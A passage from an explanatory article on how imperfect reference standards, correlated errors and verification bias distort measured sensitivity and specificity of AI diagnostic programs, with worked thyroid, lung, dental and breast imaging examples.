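| 5% | 77% | 52% | 41% |
| 1% | 51% | 30% | 25% |

In the bottom row, 10 of every 1,000 nodules are malignant. A panel with 99% specificity wrongly calls about ten of the 990 benign nodules malignant, and it finds eight of the ten cancers. More than half of the nodules it calls malignant are therefore benign, and the program's sensitivity appears to be 51%.

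The panel's missed cancers, by contrast, distort measured accuracy most where cancer is common. With a panel that finds 80% of cancers and has a specificity of 90%, the program's apparent specificity is 79.8% when 1% of the nodules are malignant, almost exactly its true value. It falls to 62.5% when 60% are malignant, as might happen among patients already scheduled for surgery. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the prevalence in their simulations.

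The same program, judged by the same panel, would thus appear to have a sensitivity of 41% in an ordinary clinic where 5% of nodules are malignant and 85% in a surgical series. The panel's false alarms would be enough to explain the difference, though ordinary patients may also be harder to diagnose. A reader who compared the two studies without accounting for those false alarms might conclude that the program performs badly on ordinary patients.

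Prevalence also matters when researchers choose a panel's voting rule. In the earlier example of three readers, accepting any single "yes" found 97% of fractures and a majority vote found 78%, but the "one yes" rule raised far more false alarms. If only 5% of the images show a fracture, a program with 90% true sensitivity and 80% true specificity would have an apparent sensitivity of about 31% against the "one yes" labels and 62% against the majority labels. When a condition is rare, a voting rule that misses more cases but raises few false alarms can be the better standard for measuring sensitivity.

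### When the program and the panel make the same mistakes

The calculations above assume that the program and the panel make errors independently. Suppose instead that each is as accurate as before, but they tend to be wrong about the same nodules. In the most extreme case, the 20 cancers that the program misses are all among the 40 that the panel misses, and the panel's 80 false alarms are all among the program's 160.

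| Nodule is really | Panel's label | AI positive | AI negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Malignant | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Malignant | Benign | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Benign | Malignant | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Benign | Benign | 80 | 640 | 720 |

The program marks all 240 nodules that the panel calls malignant and clears 660 of the 760 that the panel calls benign, so its apparent sensitivity is 100% and its apparent specificity 86.8%. It still misses 20 cancers and raises 160 false alarms, as it did when its apparent sensitivity was 66.7%.

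Between these two cases, the scores depend on how many nodules the program and the panel both get wrong. The study could count up to 100 nodules as missed cancers, namely the 20 cancers that the program misses and the 80 benign nodules that the panel wrongly calls malignant. Each shared error lowers this count by one, because the program and the panel agree on that nodule. With *s* shared errors, the apparent sensitivity is therefore (140 + *s*) out of 240 and, by the same reasoning, the apparent specificity is (560 + *s*) out of 760.

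| Nodules that both get wrong | Apparent sensitivity (true value 90%) | Apparent specificity (true value 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3% | 73.7% |
| 20 (independent errors) | 66.7% | 76.3% |
| 48 | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| 60 | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| 76 | 90.0% | 83.7% |
| 100 (the most possible) | 100% | 86.8% |

More overlap between the test's errors and the reference standard's always raises measured sensitivity and specificity, but a moderate overlap does not necessarily raise them above their true values. With 30 shared errors, 50% more than chance would produce, both are still too low. With 60, specificity is slightly too high and sensitivity is still too low. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) showed that a tendency to make the same errors can bias measured accuracy in either direction, depending on the prevalence,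 the test's true accuracy, and how much the test and reference standard overlap on missed cases and on false alarms. Methodologists had sometimes assumed that it always made a test look better.

When a test and a reference standard both have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and a moderate tendency to make the same errors, the test's measured sensitivity is too low if the disease is rare and too high if it is common. Its measured specificity is too high if the disease is rare and too low if it is common. For instance, if the two share 60% of their errors, the test's measured sensitivity is 69% at a prevalence of 10% and 89% at a prevalence of 90%. In *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023) also found that sensitivity was too high and specificity too low on a set of chest radiographs, half of which came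 from patients with lung cancer.

Errors in the reference standard can distort measured accuracy more when the condition is rare. Foody gives an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, in which the classifier has 80% sensitivity and specificity and the reference standard has 90% for both. The reference standard labels 180 cases positive. If the two make errors independently, the classifier detects 90 of those 180, an apparent sensitivity of 50%. If their errors overlap as much as possible, it detects 170, an apparent sensitivity of 94%, and its apparent positive predictive value is 65%, more than twice the true value of 31%.

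Foody also describes a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 50%, no better than chance, and judges it against a reference standard that is right 70% of the time. When the errors of the two overlap strongly, the classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect classifier, can reach 0.65, and if half of the cases are positive, its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. A program could score this well if it had learned to respond to features that mislead the panel, but random guessing could not, because its errors would coincide with the panel's only by chance.

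### Where shared errors come from

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* calls it reasonable to assume that two tests make independent errors if, for example, they work by different mechanisms. A pathologist looking at cells and a program looking at an ultrasound image come fairly close to meeting this condition, but a panel of radiologists and a program do not if they read the same ultrasound image.

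The most obvious reason an expert panel and an AI program make the same errors is that they read the same image. Both miss any lesion that leaves no trace on it, and both can find a benign nodule suspicious if, for example, a shadow from a neighbouring structure blurs its edge. Laboratory tests can also share errors. Obesity can lower the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors measure to look for prostate cancer, so two different PSA tests will tend to miss cancer in the same men. A low PSA level would not cause a biopsy to miss the cancer.

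*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) covers 44 studies of AI programs that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the labels came from people reading the same image that the program read, and another did not disclose where its labels came from. None of the 11 studies of programs that read cone-beam CT used a reference independent of the scan.

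In a study of 67 teeth from human cadavers, a single digital radiograph showed 27% of the lesions that histopathology confirmed, while cone-beam CT showed 89%. In simulations, lesions confined to the spongy inner bone appeared on a radiograph only once they were 1 mm across at an incisor or 3 mm at a molar. Both a program and a human reader will tend to miss small, deep lesions on radiographs.

*The same training and visual cues* can lead radiologists and a program to make the same errors even when the lesion is visible. Radiologists learn to suspect thyroid nodules with irregular edges or tiny calcifications, and a program trained on ultrasound images is likely to learn the same signs. Both will then tend to call benign nodules with irregular edges malignant and to miss the smooth-edged cancers described earlier. Adding more radiologists to the panel does little to correct these errors,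 because the new members have learned the same signs.

*Training on similar labels* can further increase the program's agreement with the panel. Many programs learn from images labelled by radiologists. If those radiologists systematically call a certain kind of benign nodule malignant, the program learns to do the same, and a test panel with the same habit will count its errors as correct. The program may also learn to ignore useful information. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study in which texture measurements distinguished healthy bone from lesions that were visible on cone-beam CT but that readers had missed on the radiograph. Training a program to reproduce the readers' labels would teach it to treat both as healthy.

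Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend hiding the program's output from the panel, which prevents the program from influencing the labels directly. This does not address the causes above, which operate even if the panel is unaware of the program. Alkhattab and Bokhary argue that, to address those, the reference standard needs information that the program did not receive.

Using pathology as the reference standard removes the main reason for the AI and the reference to make the same errors, but both may still miss a very small cancer, because it can be hard to see on ultrasound and easy for a biopsy needle to miss.

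### What a reader's blind spots can do to a high score

Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate how misleading a high score could be if a program simply reproduced a human reader's judgements. Suppose 100 tooth roots have lesions and the reader, using a single radiograph, sees 27 of them. A program with an apparent sensitivity of 90% marks about 24 of those 27. If it marks the 73 lesions the reader missed only as often as it raises false alarms, 2% of the time, it adds one or two more. It therefore finds about 26 of the 100 lesions, although its reported sensitivity is 90%.

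They present this as a scenario rather than a correction because a real program might detect some of the lesions that the reader could not see. The calculation also uses the reader's sensitivity measured in cadavers, which may differ in living patients.

Results for one commercial dental program are consistent with a large gap in measured accuracy between reference standards. Its sensitivity was 92.3% in a study of 20 radiographs covering 60 teeth, where one expert and one trainee labeled the teeth from the same images. In another study, of 339 teeth, two root-canal specialists labeled the teeth from cone-beam CT without knowing the program's results. A program from the same family detected 47.9% of the affected teeth, and clinicians reading the radiographs detected 65.3%. The two studies also differed in size, patients and conditions, so the reference standard may account for only part of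 the difference.

### Why the score does not reveal the direction of the error

Independent errors lower measured accuracy and strongly shared errors raise it, but researchers cannot tell from their own table which kind they have. As Obradović points out, nobody can observe how closely two tests' errors are related when the patients' true condition is unknown.

Suppose the panel again labels 240 of the 1,000 nodules malignant, and the program marks 200 of those and 140 of the other 760. The study reports a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 81.6%. Even if the researchers knew that 200 of the nodules were cancers and that the panel's sensitivity was exactly 80% and its specificity exactly 90%, at least three very different programs could have produced this result.

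| | Cancers marked, of 200 | Benign nodules marked, of 800 | True sensitivity | True specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 120 | 220 | 60% | 72.5% |
| Program B | 180 | 160 | 90% | 80% |
| Program C | 200 | 140 | 100% | 82.5% |

Program A repeats all of the panel's mistakes, 40 missed cancers and 80 false alarms, and adds another 40 missed cancers and 140 false alarms. Program C finds every cancer, including the 40 the panel missed, and repeats only half of the panel's false alarms. The reported sensitivity is 23 points too high for program A and 17 points too low for program C. Obradović proves that, when the reference standard's accuracy is known exactly, the possible pairs of true sensitivity and specificity lie on a straight line like the one from A to C. In practice, researchers do not know the panel's accuracy exactly, which widens the range further.

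Outside knowledge about the reference standard sometimes narrows the range of possible accuracy enough to show whether a study overstated or understated it. Obradović reanalysed the study that supported the emergency authorisation of BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. The reference standard was PCR, a laboratory test that detects the virus's genetic material, and the antigen test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. Based on earlier research, Obradović assumed that PCR never gives a false positive but detects only 90% of infections. The antigen test found 84.6% of the infections that PCR detected, which would be about 76% of all infections. It would therefore have missed 23.9% of infections if it found none of those that PCR missed, and 20% if it found as many of them as the data allow.

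The apparent figure was therefore too favourable under either interpretation. By these numbers, the antigen test could have detected only about 40% of the infections that PCR missed, compared with 85% of those that PCR found, so the two tests must have tended to miss the same people. This conclusion depends on the assumptions about PCR. No comparable estimate exists for most panels of radiologists, whose accuracy varies with the images, the patients and the panel's members.

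Formulas that estimate true accuracy from apparent accuracy also need an assumption about shared errors. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues tested two that assume independent errors, and both gave wrong answers when the errors were clearly related. Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2009), in *A review of solutions for diagnostic accuracy studies*, count such corrections as one of four groups of remedies. The most radical group replaces measuring accuracy with checking whether the test's results relate to patients' history, response to treatment or later illness.

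An imperfect reference standard can bias the measured difference in accuracy between two programs less than it biases each program's own score, provided that both programs are equally likely to make the same mistakes as the panel. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely related to those of the reference standard and the other's were not.

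Two equally accurate AI programs can easily have different measured sensitivities if one shares more errors with the test panel. Suppose one company trains its program on radiologists' labels and another trains its program on surgical pathology, and both programs have a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 80%. If the first program shares as many errors as possible with the test panel and the second shares them only by chance, their measured sensitivities will be 100% and 66.7%.

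## Why patients who have a biopsy differ from those who do not

Researchers can avoid many of the labelling errors described so far by studying only patients who have a tissue diagnosis, but those patients are not a random selection. Doctors biopsy a nodule because something worries them, such as its appearance on the scan, its growth or the patient's symptoms, and they leave most harmless-looking nodules alone. A study limited to biopsied nodules can therefore have nearly perfect labels and still produce a sensitivity and specificity that are wrong for patients at an ordinary clinic.

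### Partial verification, differential verification and spectrum effect

In **partial verification**, only some of the patients who had the index test receive the reference standard, and the researchers exclude the rest. The usual example is a study that includes only patients who had surgery.

In **differential verification**, every patient receives a reference standard, but the standard differs between patients, as it did for operated and unoperated nodules in Ding and colleagues' thyroid study.

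A **spectrum effect** is a change in a test's accuracy caused by the kind of patients in the study. Suppose a program correctly classifies 720 of 900 benign thyroid nodules as benign, a specificity of 80%. It is correct on 570 of the 600 nodules that are obvious cysts, and on 150 of the other 300, which are solid with blurred edges. A study that includes only the solid nodules will report a specificity of 50%. Both figures are correct for their own patients, and they would still differ if every nodule had a perfect reference standard.

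Two problems often occur together. If researchers include only nodules that surgeons removed, they leave out the patients who had no operation (partial verification), and the benign nodules that remain are mostly ones that looked suspicious (spectrum effect).

### 1,000 nodules and 289 biopsies

Suppose researchers run a test on 1,000 thyroid nodules, of which 100 are malignant. The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Doctors biopsy 80% of the nodules that test positive and 10% of those that test negative, and every biopsy result is correct.

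| | All malignant | All benign | Biopsied malignant | Biopsied benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 180 | 72 | 144 |
| Test negative | 10 | 720 | 1 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 73 | 216 |

If the researchers analyse only the 289 biopsied nodules, the test appears to find 72 of 73 cancers (a sensitivity of 98.6%) and to clear only 72 of 216 benign nodules (a specificity of 33.3%). Nine of the ten cancers that the test missed were not biopsied, which raises the apparent sensitivity. Nine-tenths of the benign nodules that it cleared were not biopsied either, which lowers the apparent specificity.

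The predictive values are still correct. Among the biopsied nodules, 72 of the 216 positive results are cancers (33.3%), the same share as in the whole group, where 90 of 270 are. Of the 73 biopsied nodules with a negative result, 72 are benign (98.6%), and so are 720 of all 730. (These percentages match the distorted sensitivity and specificity only because the example happens to have 72 true positives and 72 true negatives.)

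Some researchers keep the unbiopsied nodules and count them as benign. In this example, that would bring specificity back to 78.6%, close to its true value. Sensitivity would stay at 98.6%, because the nine unbiopsied cancers would count as correct negative results.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

The correct predictive values can be used to adjust the sensitivity and specificity. Begg and Greenes proposed a method that uses the biopsied patients to estimate how many of the others have cancer. It requires the test results of all patients, including those who had no biopsy.

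Doctors biopsied 216 of the 270 nodules that tested positive, and 72 of those, or one-third, were malignant. The researchers apply that share to all 270, which gives 90 cancers and 180 benign nodules. Doctors also biopsied 73 of the 730 nodules that tested negative, and one was malignant, so the full 730 should contain 10 cancers and 720 benign nodules. The test was therefore positive for 90 of an estimated 100 cancers and negative for 720 of an estimated 900 benign nodules, which gives a corrected sensitivity of 90% and a corrected specificity of 80%.

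Let *P* and *N* be the numbers of patients who test positive and negative, and let *p* and *n* be the shares of biopsied patients in each group who have cancer.

Corrected sensitivity = (*P* × *p*) ÷ (*P* × *p* + *N* × *n*)

Corrected specificity = *N*(1 − *n*) ÷ [*P*(1 − *p*) + *N*(1 − *n*)]

Correcting for verification bias can reverse a study's conclusion about whether a test is better at detecting cancer or at identifying patients without it. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical screening study of 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal images, 75 had a biopsy and 50 of those had cancer. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 had a biopsy and five of those had cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the imaging test has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. After correction, the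 sensitivity is 57% and the specificity is 91%.

### What the correction assumes

The method assumes that a patient's chance of having a biopsy depends only on information the researchers have recorded. The simplest version uses only the test result, so it assumes that biopsied nodules are as likely to be malignant as unbiopsied nodules with the same result.

Doctors often break this assumption. Suppose that, among the 730 nodules that tested negative, they biopsied 73 that felt hard and found five cancers instead of one. The method would then estimate 50 cancers among the 730, although there are only ten. The corrected sensitivity would be 90 out of 140, or 64%, which is further from the true 90% than the uncorrected 72 out of 77, or 93.5%.

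If the records show which nodules felt hard, the researchers can repeat the calculation separately for hard and soft nodules and add up the results. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version of the method for needle sampling in breast cancer that takes imaging and clinical information into account. The method cannot correct for a reason for biopsy that nobody recorded. Li and Wang accept this kind of statistical weighting only when its assumptions are credible, and add that it "does not manufacture missing outcomes".

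Even when the assumption holds, the corrected sensitivity may depend on very few patients. In the example of 1,000 nodules, it depends on one cancer among the 73 biopsied nodules that tested negative. If doctors had picked those 73 at random, they would have found no cancers about 35% of the time, and the corrected sensitivity would have been 100%. About 26% of the time they would have found two or more, and the corrected sensitivity would have been 82% or less. The specificity would hardly change.

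Cronin and Vickers simulated this problem with 5,000 people and a test whose true AUC was 0.75. They verified about a tenth of the people, corrected the AUC, and repeated the process. In five runs on the same data, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. Over 2,000 simulations, the average was close to the true value, but individual results varied as much as they would in a fully verified study of 100 patients.

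In published studies, corrected sensitivity can depend heavily on a single false negative when few are found. A study of a test for human papillomavirus verified 122 of its 435 participants, found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One false negative would have reduced that to 70%. A heart-scan study with 32 false negatives had a corrected sensitivity of 65%, which would have been 68% with 25 false negatives and 62% with 40.

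The correction fails if nobody who tests negative has a biopsy. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyses a screening study in which 403 men had magnetic resonance imaging, ultrasound and a PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The researchers advised a biopsy for any man with at least one positive result. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three tests, only one had a biopsy, because a separate computer program had marked a lesion on his scan. The correction would therefore assign his result to the other 220, and estimate that either all of them had cancer or none did. The paper repeats the standard advice to biopsy a random sample of people who test negative, but the risks of a biopsy are hard to justify in someone with three negative results.

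Their design is still a good way to compare tests with each other, since no single test decided who had a biopsy. Suppose the biopsies find 40 cancers, of which imaging had marked 30 and the blood test 20. Nobody knows how many cancers all the tests missed, but counting them would lower both sensitivities by the same proportion. Imaging would still have found one and a half times as many cancers as the blood test.

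### Comparing an AI with the radiologist who ordered the biopsy

A comparison between a radiologist and an AI program is unfair if one of them decided who had a biopsy. For example, the two might be equally good, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and make independent errors. They read the same 1,000 nodules, and doctors biopsy the 270 that the radiologist finds suspicious, of which 90 are cancers and 180 are benign.

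The radiologist called all 270 biopsied nodules suspicious, and so has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0% among them. The program marks 81 of the 90 cancers and clears 144 of the 180 benign nodules, so it keeps its sensitivity of 90% and its specificity of 80%. It seems to have prevented 144 unnecessary biopsies. If doctors had instead biopsied the nodules that the program marked, the program would have had a specificity of 0%, and the radiologist would have seemed to prevent unnecessary biopsies.

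Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence*, tested a commercial ultrasound program on 4,572 thyroid nodules from two Chinese hospitals. Every nodule had a needle biopsy because a radiologist had thought it might be malignant, and 3,134 (68.5%) proved benign. The program correctly classified 2,719 of the benign nodules (a specificity of 86.8%) and 1,315 of the 1,438 cancers (a sensitivity of 91.4%). Ni and colleagues conclude that the program could have reduced unnecessary biopsies from 68.5% of all nodules to 9.1%.

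The 68.5% results from how the researchers collected the cases, and any method that cleared some of the nodules would have lowered it. Clearing nodules by coin toss would have cut unnecessary biopsies to about 34% of nodules, but missed about 719 cancers. The program did far better, since only 4.3% of the nodules it cleared were malignant. This is useful evidence for the role Ni and colleagues propose, a second opinion after a radiologist has recommended a biopsy. It does not show how the program would handle nodules that radiologists had correctly left alone, some of which it might have marked.

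Recommending a biopsy is also not the same as diagnosing cancer. Under the American Thyroid Association's classification, 3,508 of the 4,572 nodules (77%) were of low suspicion. A radiologist who recommends a biopsy of such a nodule may well expect a benign result, so it is harsh to count each benign result as a mistake.

Ni and colleagues also compared the program with 21 radiologists on 260 nodules from a third hospital. The program had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for the ten senior radiologists and 0.43 for the 11 junior ones, which is slightly worse than guessing. The radiologists judged a random selection of 30 still images without clinical information. All the nodules again came from patients whom a radiologist had sent for biopsy, so the set lacked the benign nodules that radiologists recognise most easily. Radiologists who look for the same warning signs as those who referred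 the patients would be expected to do badly on the remaining nodules. The program did not have this handicap because it had played no part in choosing the cases.

### The same lung cancer models in three groups of patients

In the 2025 comparison of lung cancer prediction models mentioned earlier, a team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center measured how much accuracy varies between groups of patients. They ran eight existing models on lung nodules found by screening, on nodules found by chance, and on 373 patients whose nodules were worrying enough for a biopsy through the airways (bronchoscopy). Where a group contained several sets of patients, the table gives the lowest and highest AUC. It leaves out one set that mixed screening with chance findings.

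| Model | What it uses | Screening | Found by chance | Biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo | Clinical facts and a radiologist's description | 0.80 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.62 |
| Brock (the PanCan model) | Clinical facts and a radiologist's description | 0.79 | 0.66–0.89 | 0.50 |
| Liao | One CT scan | 0.72–0.76 | 0.66–0.78 | 0.62 |
| Sybil | One CT scan | 0.78–0.88 | 0.61–0.89 | 0.62 |
| DLSTM | Several CT scans over time | 0.73–0.74 | 0.74–0.78 | not tested |
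| TDViT | Several CT scans over time | 0.79–0.80 | 0.75–0.82 | not tested |
| DeepLungScreening | One CT scan and clinical facts | 0.78–0.81 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepLungIPN | One CT scan, clinical facts and a blood marker | not tested | 0.74–0.94 | not tested |

No model that the team could run on the biopsied patients had an AUC above 0.62, and the Brock model did no better than chance. This is probably because doctors had already used size, edges and smoking history to decide whom to biopsy. The benign nodules in this group therefore resembled the cancers on the features that the models rely on. Cancer was also much more common in this group (62%) than in the screening groups (3% to 17%), but that alone should not change an AUC, which compares malignant nodules with benign ones in pairs.

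One of the sets of nodules found by chance shows a similar effect. Its organisers matched the cancers and benign nodules for size, which removes one of the strongest clues to cancer. The Mayo model scored 0.57 on this set, compared with 0.86 on patients from Pittsburgh.

The choice of patients probably does not explain the whole drop. Most of the AI models were trained on data from a screening trial of heavy smokers, whereas 24% of the biopsied patients had never smoked and about half had had cancer before. The team also took the labels for this group from bronchoscopy reports, so if a biopsy missed a tumour, the cancer would have been labelled benign. Missing data prevented the team from testing the models that use several scans or add a blood marker, which had done best on nodules found by chance.

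The relevant column depends on how a hospital would use the model. The screening figures apply to sorting screening scans. The last column shows that the models were close to useless for a doctor who wants to spare some patients a biopsy they are about to have.

Studies that include only patients who had surgery have especially unusual benign cases. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included 301 patients who had liver, lung or breast lesions surgically removed. Doctors usually recognise a typical benign lesion, such as a fibroadenoma in the breast, from the images and leave it in place, so the benign lesions in the study were probably harder to identify than most. Of the 24 benign lung lesions, 14 were sclerosing pneumocytomas, an uncommon tumour that tends to affect middle-aged women, a group that also gets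 lung adenocarcinoma.

The radiologists' original reports were correct for all 68 malignant lung lesions but only half of the 24 benign ones. Three general-purpose language models, given only the text of the radiologists' findings, identified between 4% and 38% of the benign lesions correctly. The radiologists' 50% specificity badly understates how they would do on ordinary patients. Their perfect sensitivity is also doubtful, because a patient whose cancer the radiologist had called benign may never have had surgery and so would not be in the study.

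### How common the problem is

In *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, Cortes, Hrabak and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies of ultrasound, AI programs and gene tests for thyroid nodules with indeterminate cytology. They rated 31 (63%) at high risk of bias in the flow of patients through the study, because only patients who had surgery received the reference standard.

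Surgery-only studies are expected to raise the positive predictive value and lower the negative one. In the example of 1,000 nodules, neither changed, because the test result alone determined the chance of a biopsy. In practice, doctors also use other signs of cancer to choose among patients with the same result. When doctors picked the hard nodules, five of the 73 with negative results were cancers, and the negative predictive value fell from 98.6% to 93.2%. Surgery-only studies may therefore make gene tests, whose main purpose is to rule out cancer, look less reliable than they are.

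Selection bias can be worse when programs combine several kinds of information. Li and Wang note that a nodule may have ultrasound images but no needle sample, or a needle sample but no gene test, because earlier results were reassuring. If researchers keep only the nodules with every test, they may lose the low-risk nodules, for which avoiding a biopsy matters most.

In breast screening, the gap is among women whose mammograms look normal. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies with about a million examinations. Seven studies linked women with negative screens to a cancer registry, which can reveal cancers that screening missed. The other six reported only the cancers that screening had detected. (Elsewhere, the review credits 11 studies with including cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, so the true number with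 some follow-up may be higher.)

Missing verification can also make the AI look less accurate than it is. In nine of the 13 studies, researchers ran a program on stored mammograms and calculated what would have happened if it had been used in the screening. A woman whom only the program would have recalled did not have a biopsy at the time. If she had cancer, it can count as a correct detection only if it was diagnosed later and the researchers looked for later diagnoses.

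By the review's counts, reading with AI found more cancers than ordinary reading in only two of these nine simulations. The detection rate was higher with AI in all four studies that used it in real screening, where its marks could lead to further tests. In the Swedish MASAI trial, for example, screening with AI found 244 cancers among 39,996 women, while screening without it found 203 among 40,024. Other differences also contribute to the gap between simulations and real screening, since some of the simulations used AI only to skip readings, which cannot find extra cancers, and two of the real-screening studies compared different periods.

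In *Multi-site observational evaluation of Breast AI™-supported ultrasound risk stratification*, Malherbe, Benn and Botha (2026) used an ultrasound program to assess 1,129 women in South Africa. The program rated 508 of them as low risk, and doctors referred only four of these for further tests, which found three cancers. The researchers counted the other 504 as free of cancer without verifying this, and reported a sensitivity of 402 out of 405, or 99.3%.

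If 2% of those 504 women had an undetected cancer, the sensitivity would be about 97%, and if 5% did, about 93%. The published figures also conflict with each other. The paper places about 30% of its 142 in-situ cancers, or about 43, in the low-risk group, but its tables list only three low-risk cancers of any type. With 43 missed cancers, the sensitivity would be 89%.

Malherbe and colleagues call the problem differential verification and advise caution about their results. The problem is closer to partial verification, because most of the low-risk women had neither a biopsy nor long-term follow-up.

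### Surgery for some patients and follow-up for others

Even if every patient gets a reference standard, a problem arises when the test result decides which one. Surgery can reveal tiny cancers that would never have grown and that follow-up cannot detect. The same harmless cancer therefore counts as malignant in a patient who tested positive and had surgery, but as benign in a patient who tested negative and was followed up.

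Suppose that, of 1,000 thyroid nodules, 50 contain a cancer that will grow, 100 contain a tiny cancer that will never grow, and 850 contain no cancer. A program marks 45 of the 50 growing cancers. It cannot distinguish the tiny cancers from benign nodules and marks 20% of each (20 tiny cancers and 170 benign nodules). The table shows the program's measured accuracy under three ways of labelling the nodules.

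| Reference standard | Nodules counted as malignant | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery for everyone | 150 | 65 of 150 (43%) | 680 of 850 (80%) |
| Follow-up for everyone | 50 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 760 of 950 (80%) |
| Surgery after a positive result, follow-up after a negative one | 70 | 65 of 70 (93%) | 760 of 930 (82%) |

The mixed standard gives a higher sensitivity and specificity than either method alone. It counts the 20 tiny cancers the program happened to mark but not the 80 it missed. The program's sensitivity is 43% if the target condition is any cancer in the nodule now, and 90% if it is a cancer that will grow. The mixed standard's 93% does not measure sensitivity for either condition.

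Ni and colleagues partly avoided this problem, because every nodule in their study had a needle sample whatever the program's result. Of the 123 cancers that the program missed, 70 were papillary microcarcinomas, which measure 1 cm or less and often grow slowly or not at all. If doctors had sampled only the nodules that the program marked and had followed the others, many of those 70 might never have been diagnosed. Excluding all 70 would have raised the program's sensitivity from 91% to 96%. But some of the 123 were more serious, as 25 had grown beyond the thyroid and 23 had spread to lymph nodes in the neck.

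## Experiments that score the same test against experts and against pathology

A study with only one reference standard doesn't show how much that standard distorted its results. To find out, researchers can score the same answers twice, once against an expert panel's labels and once against pathology. The patients, images, readers and program stay the same, so any difference between the two scores must come from the labels. If the patients or the program also change, it is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the labels.

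### One hundred chest radiographs and five expert standards

Huh and colleagues made the strict kind of comparison with chest radiographs from a hospital in Seoul. Fifty came from patients with lung cancer that pathologists had confirmed, and 50 from people whose chest CT scans showed nothing abnormal. Eight of the cancers were invisible on the radiograph, and bones, the heart or other structures obscured 23.

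Ten chest radiologists from seven institutions read the radiographs separately, without clinical information, and drew a box around anything that might be malignant. Huh and colleagues turned their answers into five reference standards. One was the reading of the most experienced radiologist, who had 18 years of practice. Another was a majority vote of seven radiologists. For two more, radiologists met and agreed on their answers, two at one institution and three at another. The last applied latent class analysis, the statistical model mentioned earlier, to all ten readings.

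The table compares each expert standard with the confirmed diagnoses. Huh and colleagues averaged over repeated random samples of the radiographs, so the percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of patients.

| Expert standard | Cancers found | Normal radiographs called normal |
|---|---|---|
| Most experienced radiologist | 70.2% | 94.2% |
| Majority vote of seven | 68.8% | 100% |
| Discussion between two | 62.2% | 100% |
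| Discussion between three | 60.4% | 98.2% |
| Latent class analysis of all ten | 72.6% | 100% |

Every standard missed more than a quarter of the cancers, and adding voters barely helped. Huh and colleagues tried 502 voting panels drawn from the ten radiologists. Panels of three found 65.3% of the cancers on average, and panels of nine found 68.0%. This directly supports the earlier argument that extra experts cannot supply information the image lacks. Even a perfect reader could have found only the 42 visible cancers (84%). The panels fell well short of that, so the radiologists must also have tended to overlook the same visible cancers.

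Both discussion panels found fewer cancers than the most experienced radiologist alone. This is weak evidence against discussion, because there was only one panel of each size and the panel members may have been worse at spotting cancers than the other radiologists.

### Nine cancers that counted as false alarms

Huh and colleagues then tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that highlights suspicious areas on chest radiographs. Against the confirmed diagnoses, the program had a sensitivity of 82.6% and a specificity of 100%. Against the majority vote, the same outputs had a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 85.5%.

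An example with round numbers close to the published ones shows how this happens. Suppose the panel finds 34 of the 50 cancers and raises no false alarms. The program finds 32 of those 34 and nine of the 16 that the panel missed, for a total of 41.

| Radiographs | Number | Marked by the program | Score for those marks under the panel's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the panel found | 34 | 32 | Correct |
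| Cancers the panel missed | 16 | 9 | False alarms |
| Normal | 50 | 0 | – |

Measured against the confirmed diagnoses, the program found 41 of 50 cancers (82%) and cleared all 50 normal radiographs. Measured against the panel's labels, it found 32 of 34 cancers (94%) and cleared 57 of the 66 radiographs labelled normal (86%). The nine false positives under the panel's labels were all real cancers, and the seven cancers that both the program and the panel missed counted as true negatives.

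The program marked 94% of the cancers that the panel found but only 56% of those the panel missed. If the program's errors had been independent of the panel's, it would have marked about 82% of each group. The panel's labels would then have given the right sensitivity, because this panel raised no false alarms. The labels overstated sensitivity by 12 points entirely because the errors were correlated. Huh and colleagues suggest that the program misses some of the same cancers as radiologists because its developers trained it on cancers that experts could see on the radiograph. But it cannot simply have copied the experts, since it found more than half of the cancers that the panel missed.

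All five expert standards shifted the scores in the same direction for both the program and the radiologists. The next table gives sensitivity, then specificity. The ten radiologists in it did not help make the standards.

| Reference standard | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with the program | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed diagnoses | 66.4% / 94.2% | 72.8% / 97.7% | 82.6% / 100% |
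| Most experienced radiologist | 77.3% / 88.2% | 80.7% / 88.8% | 87.0% / 86.6% |
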